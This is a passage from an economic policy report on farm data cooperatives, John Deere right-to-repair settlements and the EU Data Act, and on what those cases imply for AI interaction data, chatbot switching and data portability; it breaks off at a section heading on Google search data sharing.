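GiSC's small membership made this worse. Its 1,400 members averaged 34 per state and grew different crops on different soils. Even with perfect records, a comparison of two corn varieties on one type of soil might have included only a handful of farms.

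Other companies also held much of the data. Tiller complained that many of farmers' trusted suppliers required records to stay in the supplier's system, where only that supplier's tools could use them. Farmobile's device could get around this for some machine data, but not for a soil test or a chemical recommendation in a supplier's database. Joining GiSC also didn't change a farmer's contract with Deere, so Deere kept its copy of the data and its right to use it.

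Finally, GiSC had trouble raising money. Investors in a new platform usually want to own part of it, but GiSC had promised ownership to its members. By 2020 those members included cotton gins, cotton marketers and farm suppliers that were cooperatives themselves, according to Texas Tech University's *GiSC Bridges Gap Between Farming and Innovation* (2020). More farmers may therefore have had an indirect stake in GiSC than its membership figures show.

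### A paying customer in Nebraska

GiSC has had more success with a narrower task. The state was pressing the Twin Platte Natural Resources District, a public body that manages groundwater in western Nebraska, to put water meters on irrigation wells. The district estimated that meters for 2,400 wells would cost $5 million to install and $2 million a year to run, according to High Plains Journal's *Collaboration brings new water management tool to Ogallala Aquifer irrigators*.

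The district chose to measure how long each pump runs, mostly from its electricity use, and multiply that time by the well's known flow rate. For example, a pump that delivers 800 gallons a minute for ten hours has drawn 480,000 gallons. GiSC stores the data and shows growers the data for their own wells in its AgHub app. The service was voluntary and free to growers, and by October 2020 it covered 47% of the district's active irrigated land.

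Every grower in the district was taking part by 2025, according to Twin Platte Natural Resources District's *Managing Groundwater at the Next Level*, a state grant application. The district planned to spend $1.398 million over three years on running and improving GiSC's platform, or about $466,000 a year, which equals the fees of 932 members at the 2018 price. GiSC was therefore still operating in 2025, with local taxpayers paying for a substantial part of its work.

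The district says the scheme has already reduced pumping. Growers avoided compulsory meters but may have given up some privacy. The district was originally to see only the farms' combined totals, but according to the 2025 application, district staff can also view individual water use. Growers may have agreed to this, since GiSC promises to get members' consent before sharing their data with government, but it is hard to refuse a public body that could require meters instead.

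### A century of milk records

The US dairy programme began with the Babcock test, introduced in 1890, which measured the butterfat in milk. Before then, buyers paid by weight, and farmers commonly watered their milk down. Once farmers were paid for fat, they wanted to know which cows produced the most. Helmer Rabild, a Danish immigrant who worked for Michigan's agriculture department, organised the first American milk-testing association in 1905 on a Danish model. The US Department of Agriculture soon hired him to start more, as the University of Illinois' *Dairy sector boasts 100 years of successful herd data collection* recounts.

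Government scientists used the associations' records to work out which bulls had the most productive daughters. A bull gives no milk, so a farmer can judge him only by his female relatives, and daughters on a single farm may do well because of good feed. Daughters in many herds give a fairer test. A standard formula in animal breeding puts the reliability of such a test, on a scale from 0 to 1, at

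*n*/(*n* + *k*), with *k* = (4 − *h*²)/*h*²,

where *n* is the number of daughters, each in a different herd, and *h*² is the share of the variation in milk yield that comes from inherited differences. If *h*² is 0.25, *k* is 15. Five daughters then give a reliability of 0.25, a hundred give 0.87 and a thousand give 0.99. A few hundred records are plenty for one bull, but breeders always have new bulls to test, so they need a steady supply of fresh records.

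Artificial insemination, which arrived in the 1930s, and later frozen semen made these evaluations much more valuable. One bull could now have daughters all over the country, so farmers everywhere could use the best bulls, and scientists had more data for identifying them.

Such a system invites free-riding, because a farmer can use the published bull rankings without contributing any records. Hutchins and Hueth, in *100 years of data sovereignty*, argue that the programme overcame this problem by also giving farmers who contribute records an immediately useful report comparing their herd with others. They also credit uniform data standards and the cooperative governance that lets farmers control how others use the data.

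More than 60 organisations now take part in the national database run by the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), and farmers own many of those that collect the records, according to CDCB's *Data Fuels Genetics*. CDCB's *Sharing Your Herd Data into the National Cooperator Database* reports that about 10,000 producers supply data voluntarily. Only certified organisations may submit records, and records that fail the quality checks go back to the farm for correction, according to CDCB's *Message Blueprint* (2025). A similar check might have caught many of the fields labelled "CORN".

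The government ran the central part of this system for decades. In the early 2010s, the USDA Agricultural Research Service asked the industry to take over data collection and genetic evaluations because it judged that the industry was ready. The agency continued its research. Dairy farmers had a public partner for about a century, and it left them with a working system.

Dairy farmers also depended less on equipment makers than crop farmers do. Staff from the milk-testing associations could take samples on the farm and send them to a laboratory without asking a manufacturer for access. This may be changing, since robotic milking machines and electronic ear tags now record much of what happens to a cow.

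### How France's Agdatahub failed

The French platform Agdatahub, a company rather than a cooperative, closed within five years despite government support and sound technology. From 2020, its secure portal let farmers decide which manufacturers and service providers could exchange their data. In 2023, it coordinated a European project to prepare a common space for agricultural data.

In July 2024, AgDataHub's board voted to put the company under public governance. The French Ministry of Agriculture promised in *Le conseil d'administration d'AgDataHub vote le passage de la société en gouvernance* (2024) that the first uses of the shared data, in areas such as animal genetics and wine, would begin by the end of that year. Instead, the company went into liquidation at year's end.

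In *Sharing agricultural data*, Eustache blames a lack of practical uses. Farmers could manage their permissions but gained little by granting them, and manufacturers that already sold complete services had little reason to share. Public funding did not last. The government also did not open some of its own data, including maps of farmers' fields, that could have made the platform more useful. GiSC, by contrast, had persuaded the US government to send it similar maps.

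A French free-software publisher took over the business in 2025 and hopes to run it in a more cooperative way.

### Which conditions mattered?

Common standards and public support are probably not enough, because Agdatahub had both for several years and still failed. The dairy programme and the Nebraska water scheme also gave each farmer something useful in return for a simple, well-defined measurement. A dairy farmer learns which cows are doing well, and an irrigator learns how much water a pump has drawn. For its original platform, GiSC instead asked farmers to collect nearly everything about their farms, hoping the data would prove valuable later.

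This explanation is plausible, but four schemes are too few to establish it, especially since we already know how each one turned out. The dairy programme started before any company had a large collection of milk records, while GiSC had to compete with manufacturers and seed companies that already had farmers' data. Public support may also be partly a result of success, because governments are more willing to keep paying for something that works. A better test would cover many more schemes, including JoinData in the Netherlands and DjustConnect in Belgium, which also share farm data with farmers' permission.

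A newer American project, the National Agricultural Producers Data Cooperative, has public money but has not yet shown that it can attract many farmers. Universities lead it, and the US Department of Agriculture gave it $957,350 for its third round of work, according to University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *UNL faculty continue leadership in creation of national ag data network*. Portland State University's *NAPDC Agricultural Data Governance Project* describes how a group that includes universities, companies and farm organisations began drafting the cooperative's rules for handling data in May 2025. If the explanation above is right, the cooperative's prospects depend less on those rules than on finding a use for the data that helps each farmer within a season or two.

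## What did right-to-repair laws and lawsuits open up?

Farmers who got little from cooperatives could still turn to legislators and courts. Their campaigns were mostly about repairs rather than data, and had considerable success. In 2026 Deere agreed to offer farmers and independent mechanics repair software equivalent to what its dealers use. But it did not agree to share the records it collects from all its customers' machines, which matter most for a data flywheel.

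### How software ties a repair to a dealer

Suppose a sensor fails in the system that cleans a tractor's exhaust. An electronic control unit, one of several small computers that run the machine, stores a fault code and may reduce the engine's power, which is known as limp mode. The farmer needs software to interpret the code, test the new sensor, clear the code and restore full power. If the failed part is a control unit, a replacement may not work until somebody loads Deere's program onto it and matches it to the tractor. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, calls this step "pairing".

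Deere's dealers do this work with a program called Service ADVISOR. Deere offered everyone else a weaker program, Customer Service ADVISOR. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the FTC complained that this version could not reprogram control units, gave only partial diagnostic access and left out Deere's troubleshooting database. An independent mechanic could therefore do all the physical work on a repair and still need a dealer to finish it.

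When a crop is ready to harvest, waiting for a dealer can cost more than the repair itself. Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer who became a leading critic of Deere, said a dealership kept his fertiliser spreader for 28 days in 2019 (Farm Policy News, *Deere Must Face FTC Right to Repair Lawsuit, Judge Rules*, 2025). Deere benefits when dealers do the repairs because dealers fit Deere parts. The FTC's complaint cited internal documents in which the company treated its repair restrictions as a way to sell more parts.

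### Permission to break the lock

Farmers got their first opening in 2015, when a copyright exemption that Deere opposed let owners unlock engine software for repairs. In 2018 the government extended it to people working on an owner's behalf, such as independent mechanics. In 2024 it added another exemption, which lets owners of vehicles, including farm machines, break digital locks to copy and share the vehicles' operational data.

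The exemptions let farmers break the locks, but they don't require Deere to supply any software, and US law still bans the sale of tools designed mainly for breaking such locks. A farmer with unusual programming skills could use the exemptions, but most farmers would need a program that nobody could sell them without legal risk. The exemptions also lapse every three years unless the government renews them.

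### A promise in 2023, then a law

In January 2023 Deere signed a memorandum of understanding with the American Farm Bureau Federation, promising farmers and independent mechanics access to manuals, diagnostic tools and software on "fair and reasonable" terms. Deere did not have to reveal trade secrets or help anyone override safety features, emissions controls or power limits. In return, the Farm Bureau agreed not to support state or federal repair laws that went further than the memorandum. Several other manufacturers soon signed similar agreements.

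The memorandum favoured Deere, because the country's largest farm organisation agreed to stay out of the campaign for stronger laws and farmers got a promise that was hard to enforce. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* reports that under such agreements the repair tools were often unavailable, unreasonably expensive or worse than those dealers had.

Colorado's Consumer Right to Repair Agricultural Equipment Act, passed in April 2023 and in force since January 2024, requires manufacturers to provide owners and independent mechanics with parts, software, tools and manuals. The state can treat a refusal as a deceptive trade practice. The Act protects trade secrets and does not allow repairers to disable safety systems permanently or break emissions rules. These exceptions are open to dispute, because a tool that can install the correct program on a new control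 unit might also install an altered one.

Most other state repair laws cover different products. Arnold & Porter's *John Deere's $99 Million Settlement and the Accelerating State Right-to-Repair Landscape* (2026) lists California, Minnesota, New York, Oregon and Washington alongside Colorado as states whose laws cover consumer electronics and other goods, with laws in Connecticut and Texas due to take effect later in 2026. New York and Minnesota exempted farm equipment when they passed their laws. Minnesota's attorney general nevertheless joined the antitrust lawsuit against Deere, which sought repair access for farmers that the state's repair law had not given them.

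In October 2025, members of Congress introduced the FARM Act, which would require manufacturers across the country to provide parts, software and tools for farm equipment. The National Farmers Union still wants a permanent national law after Deere's settlements, according to Farm Policy News' *FTC Settlement Secures Right to Repair for Farmers*. The settlements last ten years and bind only Deere, while a law could cover every manufacturer indefinitely.

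### Can Deere monopolise repairs it doesn't carry out?

Farmers began suing Deere under antitrust law in 2022, and a judge combined their cases into a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of a large group. The FTC, Illinois and Minnesota brought a similar case in January 2025, and Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin joined the next month. They argued that Deere had monopolised repairs that need its full software, raising prices and causing delays.

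Raza (2026) reported in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* that Deere called the government's case baseless and argued that it could not monopolise a service it did not provide. The dealers who do the repairs are independent businesses. Judge Iain Johnston rejected this argument in June 2025, holding that what matters is whether a company can control prices or exclude competitors. Deere decided who got the full software, so it could decide who competed for repairs, and it profited by selling parts.

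Whether repairs to Deere machines are a market of their own is a harder question, because farmers who dislike Deere's repair terms can buy another brand, which should limit what its dealers charge. But in a 1992 case about Kodak's copiers, the Supreme Court accepted that this may not protect buyers who can't work out what a machine will cost over its lifetime. Johnston found it plausible that farmers couldn't work this out, since even those who knew about the restrictions might not foresee how much they would matter years later.

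Johnston was deciding only whether the government's case could proceed, not whether Deere had broken the law. Both cases settled without a verdict. Deere & Company (2026) announced the farmers' settlement on 6 April, saying it involved "no finding of wrongdoing", and the FTC announced its own on 8 July. In January 2025, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against suing because he thought the lawsuit would disrupt settlement talks.

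### What Deere agreed to provide

The FTC's settlement is a court order that lists 27 functions. They include reading and clearing fault codes, calibrating equipment, reprogramming control units, restoring power after an emissions shutdown and searching technical manuals, with AI-assisted search if dealers have it. Deere delivers most of them through Operations Center PRO Service, a newer program that it sells to owners and mechanics.

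| | Farmers' class settlement | FTC and five-state settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $99 million for farmers, before fees | $1 million for the states' costs |
| Machines | Larger tractors, combines, planters, sprayers and other large equipment | All Deere farm equipment that relies on electronics |
| Length | 10 years | 10 years, longer if Deere breaks the terms |
| Farmers' own claims | Members give up repair claims covered by the settlement | Unaffected |
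| Who can enforce it | The court, on behalf of the class | The FTC and the five states, through the court |
| Approval | Preliminary, with a hearing on 19 January 2027 | Filed 8 July 2026 for the judge's signature |

The FTC still listed its case as pending at the end of July, but Deere had already promised to follow the proposed terms until the judge approved or rejected them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), however, gives Deere until 31 December 2026 to provide offline repairs, alerts about a machine's condition and much of its troubleshooting database.

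The farmers' settlement, like the FTC's, covers tools that Deere has yet to develop, as the University of Maryland's *In re: Deere & Company Repair Services Antitrust Litigation* explains. 404 Media gave this coverage as one reason to prefer the FTC's settlement. Both settlements require Deere to release a new tool once more than half of its US dealer locations have it. Deere and the class's lawyers have since agreed that courts should interpret the two lists of repair tools identically, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). The main advantages of the FTC's settlement are its clearer rules on price and its stronger enforcement.

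Critics expect trouble over prices. Willie Cade, a repair campaigner, warned that the "fair and reasonable" standard in the farmers' settlement neither capped prices nor guaranteed farmers the price dealers pay. The FTC's order lists seven factors for judging a price, including the dealers' net cost, Deere's own costs, other manufacturers' prices and what farmers and mechanics can afford. It doesn't say how much weight each factor gets, so Deere could still charge farmers more than dealers and defend the difference. But Deere has to explain its prices in regular reports to the FTC and the states, and they can ask the court to hold Deere in contempt.

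The order also requires Deere to instruct its dealers to "actively and aggressively promote" PRO Service, even though each customer who uses it may bring the dealer less repair work. Dealers may not retaliate against farmers who fix their own machines, but a dealer who doesn't mention the software would be hard to catch. Deere must therefore also notify recent customers directly once the judge signs the order.

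One gap is outside Deere's control because some of its machines use engines from another manufacturer, which the public version of the order calls "Company A". Deere must try to get that company's approval before it can offer certain functions for those engines, such as reprogramming their control units.

### Who gets the $99 million?

The class has more than 200,000 members, who paid for dealer repairs between January 2018 and May 2026. Cade's analysis for 404 Media assumed that about $79 million would remain after legal fees, or $395 per member. Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026) puts legal fees at up to $45 million and litigation expenses at up to $6 million. If both reach those limits, at most $48 million would remain, or $240 per member. Payments will vary, and members who file claims will get more if many others don't.

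The settlement looks better as a share of the estimated harm. Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, quotes a report that $99 million is 26% to 53% of what farmers overpaid, according to a court document, compared with 5–15% in a typical settlement. That implies total overcharges of about $190 million to $380 million. US antitrust law triples damages won at trial, so a complete victory might have been worth roughly $560 million to $1.1 billion. Cade is therefore right that the fund is a small fraction of what farmers could have won, but they could also have lost or waited years for an appeal.

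Each farmer's payment depends on the hours of labour that dealers spent on the farmer's machines:

payment = *F* × *h*/*H*,

where *F* is the money left after fees, *h* is the claimant's labour hours and *H* is the total for all valid claims. The cost of parts doesn't count, although members give up claims about parts as well. Farm Action also warns that members who do nothing receive no money but still lose the right to bring the covered claims.

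Cade objects that the process relies on labour-hour records only Deere holds. During the lawsuit, Deere gave the farmers' lawyers the hours recorded for each machine, and the administrators use them to fill in claim forms. Farmers can submit their own proof, so someone who kept every invoice since 2018 can correct a mistake. But farmers cannot check each other's records, and because the fund is fixed, hours wrongly credited to one farmer reduce everyone else's payments.

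Wilson had been a lead plaintiff before he turned against the settlement. Neeley (2026) reported in *Farmer Fights Deere's $99M Settlement* that he asked the court to reject it because it offered farmers too little. In August the court found that he had given no evidence for the misconduct he suggested by the class's lawyers. The court called the settlement "fair, reasonable, adequate" in its preliminary approval.

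Wilson then examined the records of 13 farms, including his own. He alleged that they contained duplicates, lacked some invoices and assigned repairs to farmers who had already sold the machine (Martin, *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines*, 2026). Thirteen farms are too few to show how common such errors are, especially if their owners already suspected a problem. Wilson asked for corrections and at least 90 more days, but a judge refused his emergency request in early December (DTN Progressive Farmer, *Judge Denies Farm Challenge to $99M John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, 2026).

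According to *Deadline approaching for eligible farmers to opt out* (Johnson, 2026), farmers had until 4 December to leave the class and keep their right to sue, and one repair advocate urged them to do so. Those who stayed have until 31 December to file a claim. The court can still reject the settlement after the hearing in January.

### Are farmers using the new tools?

Deere reported about a thousand daily users of PRO Service a year after its launch, according to a WIRED article that Tsai quotes. That is far fewer than the 450,000 people who use the Operations Center each month, but farmers don't repair a tractor every day. If a typical customer used PRO Service on five days a year, a thousand daily users would mean about 73,000 different people over the year. The number of completed repairs, and how many of them once needed a dealer, would be a better measure.

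It is too early to judge the settlements by their effect on repair prices, because Deere had not released several of the promised functions at the start of December 2026. Repairs could become cheaper if farmers do the work themselves, independent mechanics charge less, or dealers cut prices to keep customers. A fair test would compare the same repairs before and after the change, and include other manufacturers' machines to account for general increases in wages and parts prices.

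Deere has some of the data for such a test, in a data set that combines its dealers' repair revenue, parts sales, profits and customer pricing. The FTC, the states and the farmers asked for it during their lawsuits, but the judge denied the request in July 2025, according to Western Ag Network's *Judge Denies Access to John Deere Database in Right-to-Repair Lawsuits* (2025). The settlement order requires Deere to report the prices and terms on which it provides repair tools, and complaints about them, but does not specifically require it to report what dealers charge for repairs.

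### What the EU Data Act adds

American campaigners asked for tools, whereas the EU's Data Act gives farmers free access to their machines' records. Farmers can have the records sent to someone else, such as an independent mechanic, though the manufacturer may charge a business that receives them. Products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must also give users direct access to the data where relevant and technically feasible.

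The Act covers raw readings and data the manufacturer has cleaned up enough to use, but generally not the conclusions the manufacturer draws from them. A farmer can get the engine's temperature history but may have no right to Deere's prediction that the engine is about to fail. The Act also doesn't require Deere to supply the software for reprogramming a control unit, so a mechanic might diagnose a fault from the data but be unable to finish the repair.

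The recipient may not use the data to develop a connected product that competes with the one that generated the data. A start-up could use records from Deere tractors to offer a maintenance service, but not to design a rival tractor. This protects manufacturers' incentive to invest in sensors. The restriction applies even when the farmer would be happy to help a new manufacturer, so the Act opens up competition in services much more than in machines.

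Manufacturers can also withhold data in exceptional cases if disclosure is very likely to cause them serious economic harm by exposing trade secrets. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting them also refuse when trade secrets might leak to countries with weaker legal protection. Farmers would find it hard to challenge a refusal without seeing the data.

### Tools, a machine's own records and everyone's records

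Colorado's law and the two US settlements mainly give farmers a right to repair tools. With PRO Service, a farmer can find a fault, fit a part and get the tractor running again. Deere loses some control over who does repairs, but it still collects the same data. It may even collect more, because PRO Service is part of the Operations Center, and a repair once done in an independent workshop can now leave a record with Deere.

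The Data Act gives farmers a right to their own machines' records, and the FTC's order gives Americans some of the same access by letting them view live and stored readings. These records help answer questions about one machine, such as whether its fuel use has risen, but they are much less useful for predicting rare breakdowns. If a gearbox fault affects one tractor in 10,000 each year, an independent service with data from 5,000 tractors would see it about once every two years, while Deere would see it about 100 times a year.

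Such a service could build its own data pool by persuading many more farmers to send it their records. The Data Act makes this legal and technically easier in Europe, but someone still has to recruit the farmers one at a time. GiSC's experience suggests that recruiting can be slow unless each farmer gets something useful right away.

None of these measures gives outsiders the pooled records themselves. The FTC's order comes closest, because it gives them some of what Deere has learned from those records. When dealers can't solve a problem, they send it to Deere's Dealer Technical Assistance Center, whose engineers publish solutions for other dealers. Under the order, farmers and independent mechanics can search those solutions too. They will also receive Deere's alerts about their machines' condition, which probably draw on experience with many other machines.

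But the order excludes the reports that dealers send Deere before it publishes a solution. An independent mechanic can look up the known remedy for a leaking valve, but can't count how often the valve fails, check whether Deere chose the best remedy or find a pattern its engineers missed. A rival also couldn't use the published solutions to train a system that predicts failures as well as Deere's, because it would lack the millions of readings from machines that did and did not break down.

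## How far do the tractor cases carry over to AI?

Switching suppliers is easier for a chatbot user, who can open a rival's product in another browser tab, than for a Deere customer, who has to replace equipment worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. AI users also have more suppliers to choose from. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets programmers reach many companies' models through one connection and has no equivalent for tractors. OpenRouter carried models from 85 developers in December 2025, up from 43 in January.

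The markets are more alike in the value of one customer's record. In both, the record is useful to that customer but adds almost nothing to a pool that already covers millions of others.

| | Farm machinery | AI products |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of switching | High, because the customer owns an expensive machine | Low for a chatbot, higher for an agent set up for one firm |
| Suppliers | A few large manufacturers | Dozens of developers, a handful of them near the front |
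| Using several at once | Expensive for machines, easier for data services | Common |
| One customer's record alone | Helps run that farm | Helps personalise answers |
| What the supplier learns from the pool | How machines fail and how they are used | What people ask for and how they react to the result |

### Do AI users switch?

Many people use more than one chatbot. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users in late 2025 and found that, of 170 active users, 82% had used at least two chatbots in the previous six months and 53% at least three. The researchers conclude that switching costs are negligible, but they recruited mostly through Reddit and professional networks, which attract people who like trying new technology.

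Using a second chatbot also doesn't mean leaving the first. Of 69 paying ChatGPT users, 44% said they would keep their plan if the price rose by a quarter, and only 20% said they would move to a competitor. People whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who had started with another chatbot rated it 2.82. Habit could explain this gap, but so could the fact that people who like their first chatbot have little reason to look for another.

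Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using several models in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still gave more than 90% of their use to one model. A second supplier therefore gets less than a tenth of such a firm's interaction data, and contracts may limit training on that data.

Firms may concentrate their use on one model because they prefer it, not because switching is hard. On OpenRouter, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025, and the leading model usually kept its place for only a few months. Tractor brands do not change places that fast. But OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so other customers probably switch less.

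### What people can take with them

Someone who changes assistants may want to bring their past conversations and the "memory", the assistant's notes on their circumstances and preferences. Google began offering tools to import both into Gemini in March 2026, as Sanglaji announced in *Make the switch* (2026). To move conversations, the user downloads a file from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads it to Gemini. To move the memory, the user pastes a prompt from Google into the old assistant, then pastes the answer into Gemini.

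Anthropic's import tool for Claude is also a prompt, as Willison (2026) pointed out. The user gives the prompt to the old assistant, so the method needs no help from the old supplier, but it works only if the assistant gives a complete answer. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls the tool experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

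One model's notes may also be less useful to another model. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested two small open-weight models, Llama and Qwen, on 48 invented histories, with 160 questions about each. Qwen answered 47% correctly from its own notes but 34% from Llama's. Llama answered 38% correctly from its own notes but 48% from Qwen's, because Qwen's notes preserved more of the facts. With the full transcript, Llama scored 71% and Qwen 91%.

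The researchers then tried to repair the inherited notes without the original history, but they did not get back to 90% of the accuracy the new model achieved with its own notes in any of the 48 cases. Larger models may take better notes, but no model can recover a fact that the notes left out. A user who can take the whole chat history is better off doing so than relying on the memory alone.

European law gives people a right to much of this material. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) explains that under Article 20 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, people can get the personal data they provided to a company in a machine-readable format and pass it to another company. The first company must send the data directly if that is technically feasible. In practice, direct transfers are rare, though downloads are common, according to *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) from the Data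 Transfer Initiative, which works with technology companies on moving personal data between services.

A user's own messages are clearly data the user provided, but it is less clear whether the memory is. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 80 people's ChatGPT data and found that the system had more control than the user over what went into the memory.

Google's tools were also unavailable to many of the people with the strongest rights. *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* excludes users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, as well as work and school accounts.

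### What the old supplier keeps

Nobody can hand back what a model learned from a conversation. Training on the conversation very slightly changes a huge number of weights, which also reflect everyone else's conversations. A departing user can copy the chats and delete the originals, but the trained model stays as it is. Deere's customers can similarly download their yield maps, but not the fault diagnosis that Deere improved with their records.

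Advocates of portability mostly accept this limit. The Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* says the right to move data should cover personal data used to customise a service but not training data or model weights. Such a right makes it easier for customers to leave, because they can take the data used for within-user learning with them. It does much less to reduce the advantage a developer gains from across-user learning.

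Exports could still help a rival build its own pool of data if enough people moved. Google says it uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. A ChatGPT history contains ChatGPT's answers and the user's replies to them, so each time a user imports one, Google gets some of a competitor's interaction data.

Many people would have to do this to shrink the incumbent's lead substantially. In the earlier worked example, the incumbent led by 8.2 points when *k* was 1 billion. If the entrant received copies of 1% of the incumbent's records, the lead would shrink only to 8.0 points. With 10% it would be 6.7 points, and with half it would be 2.5. These figures overstate how much the records would help the entrant, because old chats record reactions to another company's old model.

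### Do agents make AI more like a tractor?

An agent may be harder to replace than a chatbot because the customer has built more around it. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness" that includes tools, memory, working files and permissions. Suppose a firm has connected an agent to its accounts and a dozen other services, and corrected it hundreds of times. A new supplier's agent would need the same access, and somebody would have to check that it used that access safely. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) adds that moving an agent between software frameworks means rewriting the code that manages its memory or translating its files and prompts.

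The history itself can be valuable. In an experiment in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), an agent that kept notes on earlier tasks succeeded more often on all three business platforms than one that started afresh each time. On ServiceNow, which companies use to handle internal requests, it also cost 43.7% less per task. A firm that had to abandon such notes would pay more until the new agent had learned the same things. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes, as a theory to test, that years of accumulated memory will raise switching costs and concentrate markets.

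But the ServiceNow result also suggests that a replacement could catch up quickly. The agent started with an empty folder and achieved its average saving in a single pass through the tasks, so a new agent might do about as well on its first pass. The notes were also files, which are easy to copy if the customer controls the folder.

AI agents can also do much of the work of switching providers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that they will match up data formats and test new connections, so lock-in that comes only from the effort of migrating will disappear. Lock-in would last where customers cannot export their context or their business partners refuse to move. Cursor's loss of programmers to Claude Code is further evidence against strong lock-in.

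Much therefore depends on who controls the harness. A firm that keeps its agent's notes, files and permissions on its own systems can switch to another model. If one supplier hosts all of this and makes the model, the firm is closer to the farmer whose sprayer had to connect to Deere every three days. But it would have no expensive machine to sell if it switched, so agents probably make the AI market only partly like the tractor market. Researchers could measure the difficulty of switching by moving real firms' work to a new agent, with and without the old notes, and recording how long the new agent took to match the old one's cost and quality.

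### Could AI users bargain together?

Users who cannot get better terms alone might get them as a group. Mendonça and colleagues distinguish data unions, which negotiate with outside companies, from data cooperatives, which mainly let members govern their data together. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that trusted organisations negotiate with AI developers over payment, permitted uses and reporting. Their proposal covers user records from AI products. They argue that because information costs almost nothing to copy, competing sellers drive its price towards zero. They also want governments to confirm that joint bargaining does not break antitrust law, which generally stops competitors from agreeing on prices.

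Some groups have begun pooling chats. The ChatGPT Data Collective launched in July 2025 in partnership with Vana, a project that promotes user-owned data (SiliconANGLE, *ChatGPT Data Collective launches to give users control*, 2025). Members upload their chat histories and receive digital tokens based on the quantity and quality of their data. Token holders vote on who may use the pool (Techzine, *ChatGPT Data Collective gives users control over their data*).

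At least one such pool has found a customer. In Vana's press release *Spotify Users Vote to Sell Their Data*, a group of Spotify listeners announced that they had licensed their pooled listening records to SoloAI, an AI entertainment company. But selling copies to a newcomer is much easier than bargaining with the company that already has the originals. Users who join a chat collective still have the same contract with OpenAI, just as farmers who joined GiSC still had the same contract with Deere.

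Chat pools have one clear advantage over GiSC. The AI product records every exchange automatically, so members do not have to fill in missing fields. But chat pools are worse at giving each member a prompt and useful return, which seemed to matter most in farming. Dairy farmers who contributed milk records learned which cows to keep, while chat pool members receive a token that is worth only what somebody will pay for it.

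Getting enough people to take part is the bigger obstacle. GiSC attracted fewer than one in a thousand American farms. In the worked example, the incumbent's product would lose about 0.005 points of quality if one in a thousand users withheld their chats, and 3.3 points if half did. Opting out of training takes a minute, and Data Leverage's *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* encourages people to control how companies use their data and to switch products. But one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users is 1.2 million people, and a developer would hardly notice if they all withheld their chats.

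AI developers can also buy permission to train on data from individual customers. Meta released a coding agent in August 2026 that costs much less if the customer lets Meta train on the work, according to Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026). The discount shows that Meta thinks records of this work are worth paying for, and it gives every programmer an immediate reason not to join a boycott.

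Groups with scarce records have better prospects. Developers generally need a business customer's consent before they train on its data, so a hundred hospitals or law firms could negotiate together over records that developers cannot easily get elsewhere. They would need permission under antitrust law and a way to protect patients and clients.

Employees could bargain with their employer over what it agrees to. American screenwriters made AI a central issue in their 2023 strike and won protections for their work, but *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that their agreement did not settle whether studios may train models on their scripts. The writers could halt production, a far stronger threat than chatbot users can make.

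### Which lessons carry over?

Farming is a good guide to what contracts and remedies can do in AI, because in both industries their effect depends on who holds the data and who writes the terms. Calling users the owners of their chats will probably change as little as calling farmers the owners of their data did. Chat exports, like repair tools, are likely to help individuals while leaving the pooled data with the supplier.

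The farm cases provide almost no evidence about how fast AI models improve with data. Crop results arrive once a year, while feedback on AI models arrives within seconds, and Deere has published no learning curve for its fault predictions. Deere's large market share is no guide to AI either, because farmers cannot switch tractors as easily as people switch chatbots.

The difference in speed also means that a slow remedy would help less in AI. American farmers won their first copyright exemption for repairs in 2015 and Deere's broad promise of repair tools in 2026. A tractor from 2015 may still be in use and benefit from those tools. But Meta's reward model went out of date within about three months, so a competitor would gain little from getting access to interaction data after an eleven-year dispute.

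## Can the law make AI developers share interaction data, and should it?

The closest thing to a duty to share interaction data applies to Google's search engine. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified which search records Google must give competing search engines, how it must protect the people who made the searches, and what it may charge. Providers of chatbots that search the web can get the data too. No regulator has yet required AI developers to share chatbot conversations.

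### Why Google's first offer found one customer

Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines on fair terms. Google opened a licensing programme the day before the requirement took effect, but it released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. PPC Land, a marketing news site that examined the European Commission's published reasoning, reports that this rule and a similar one for results removed 90–100% of unique queries.

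The surviving queries were the popular ones, which even a small engine like Cliqz could answer well. Rivals lack the rare queries. DuckDuckGo, a search company that stands to benefit from the order, cites evidence from the US case against Google. Of 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or Bing in one week, 93% appeared only on Google and 4% only on Bing (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*).

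Google's data were also 4.5 months old on average, and a full quarterly set for Europe cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million. The one company that took a licence bought only a small sample.

### What rivals will get

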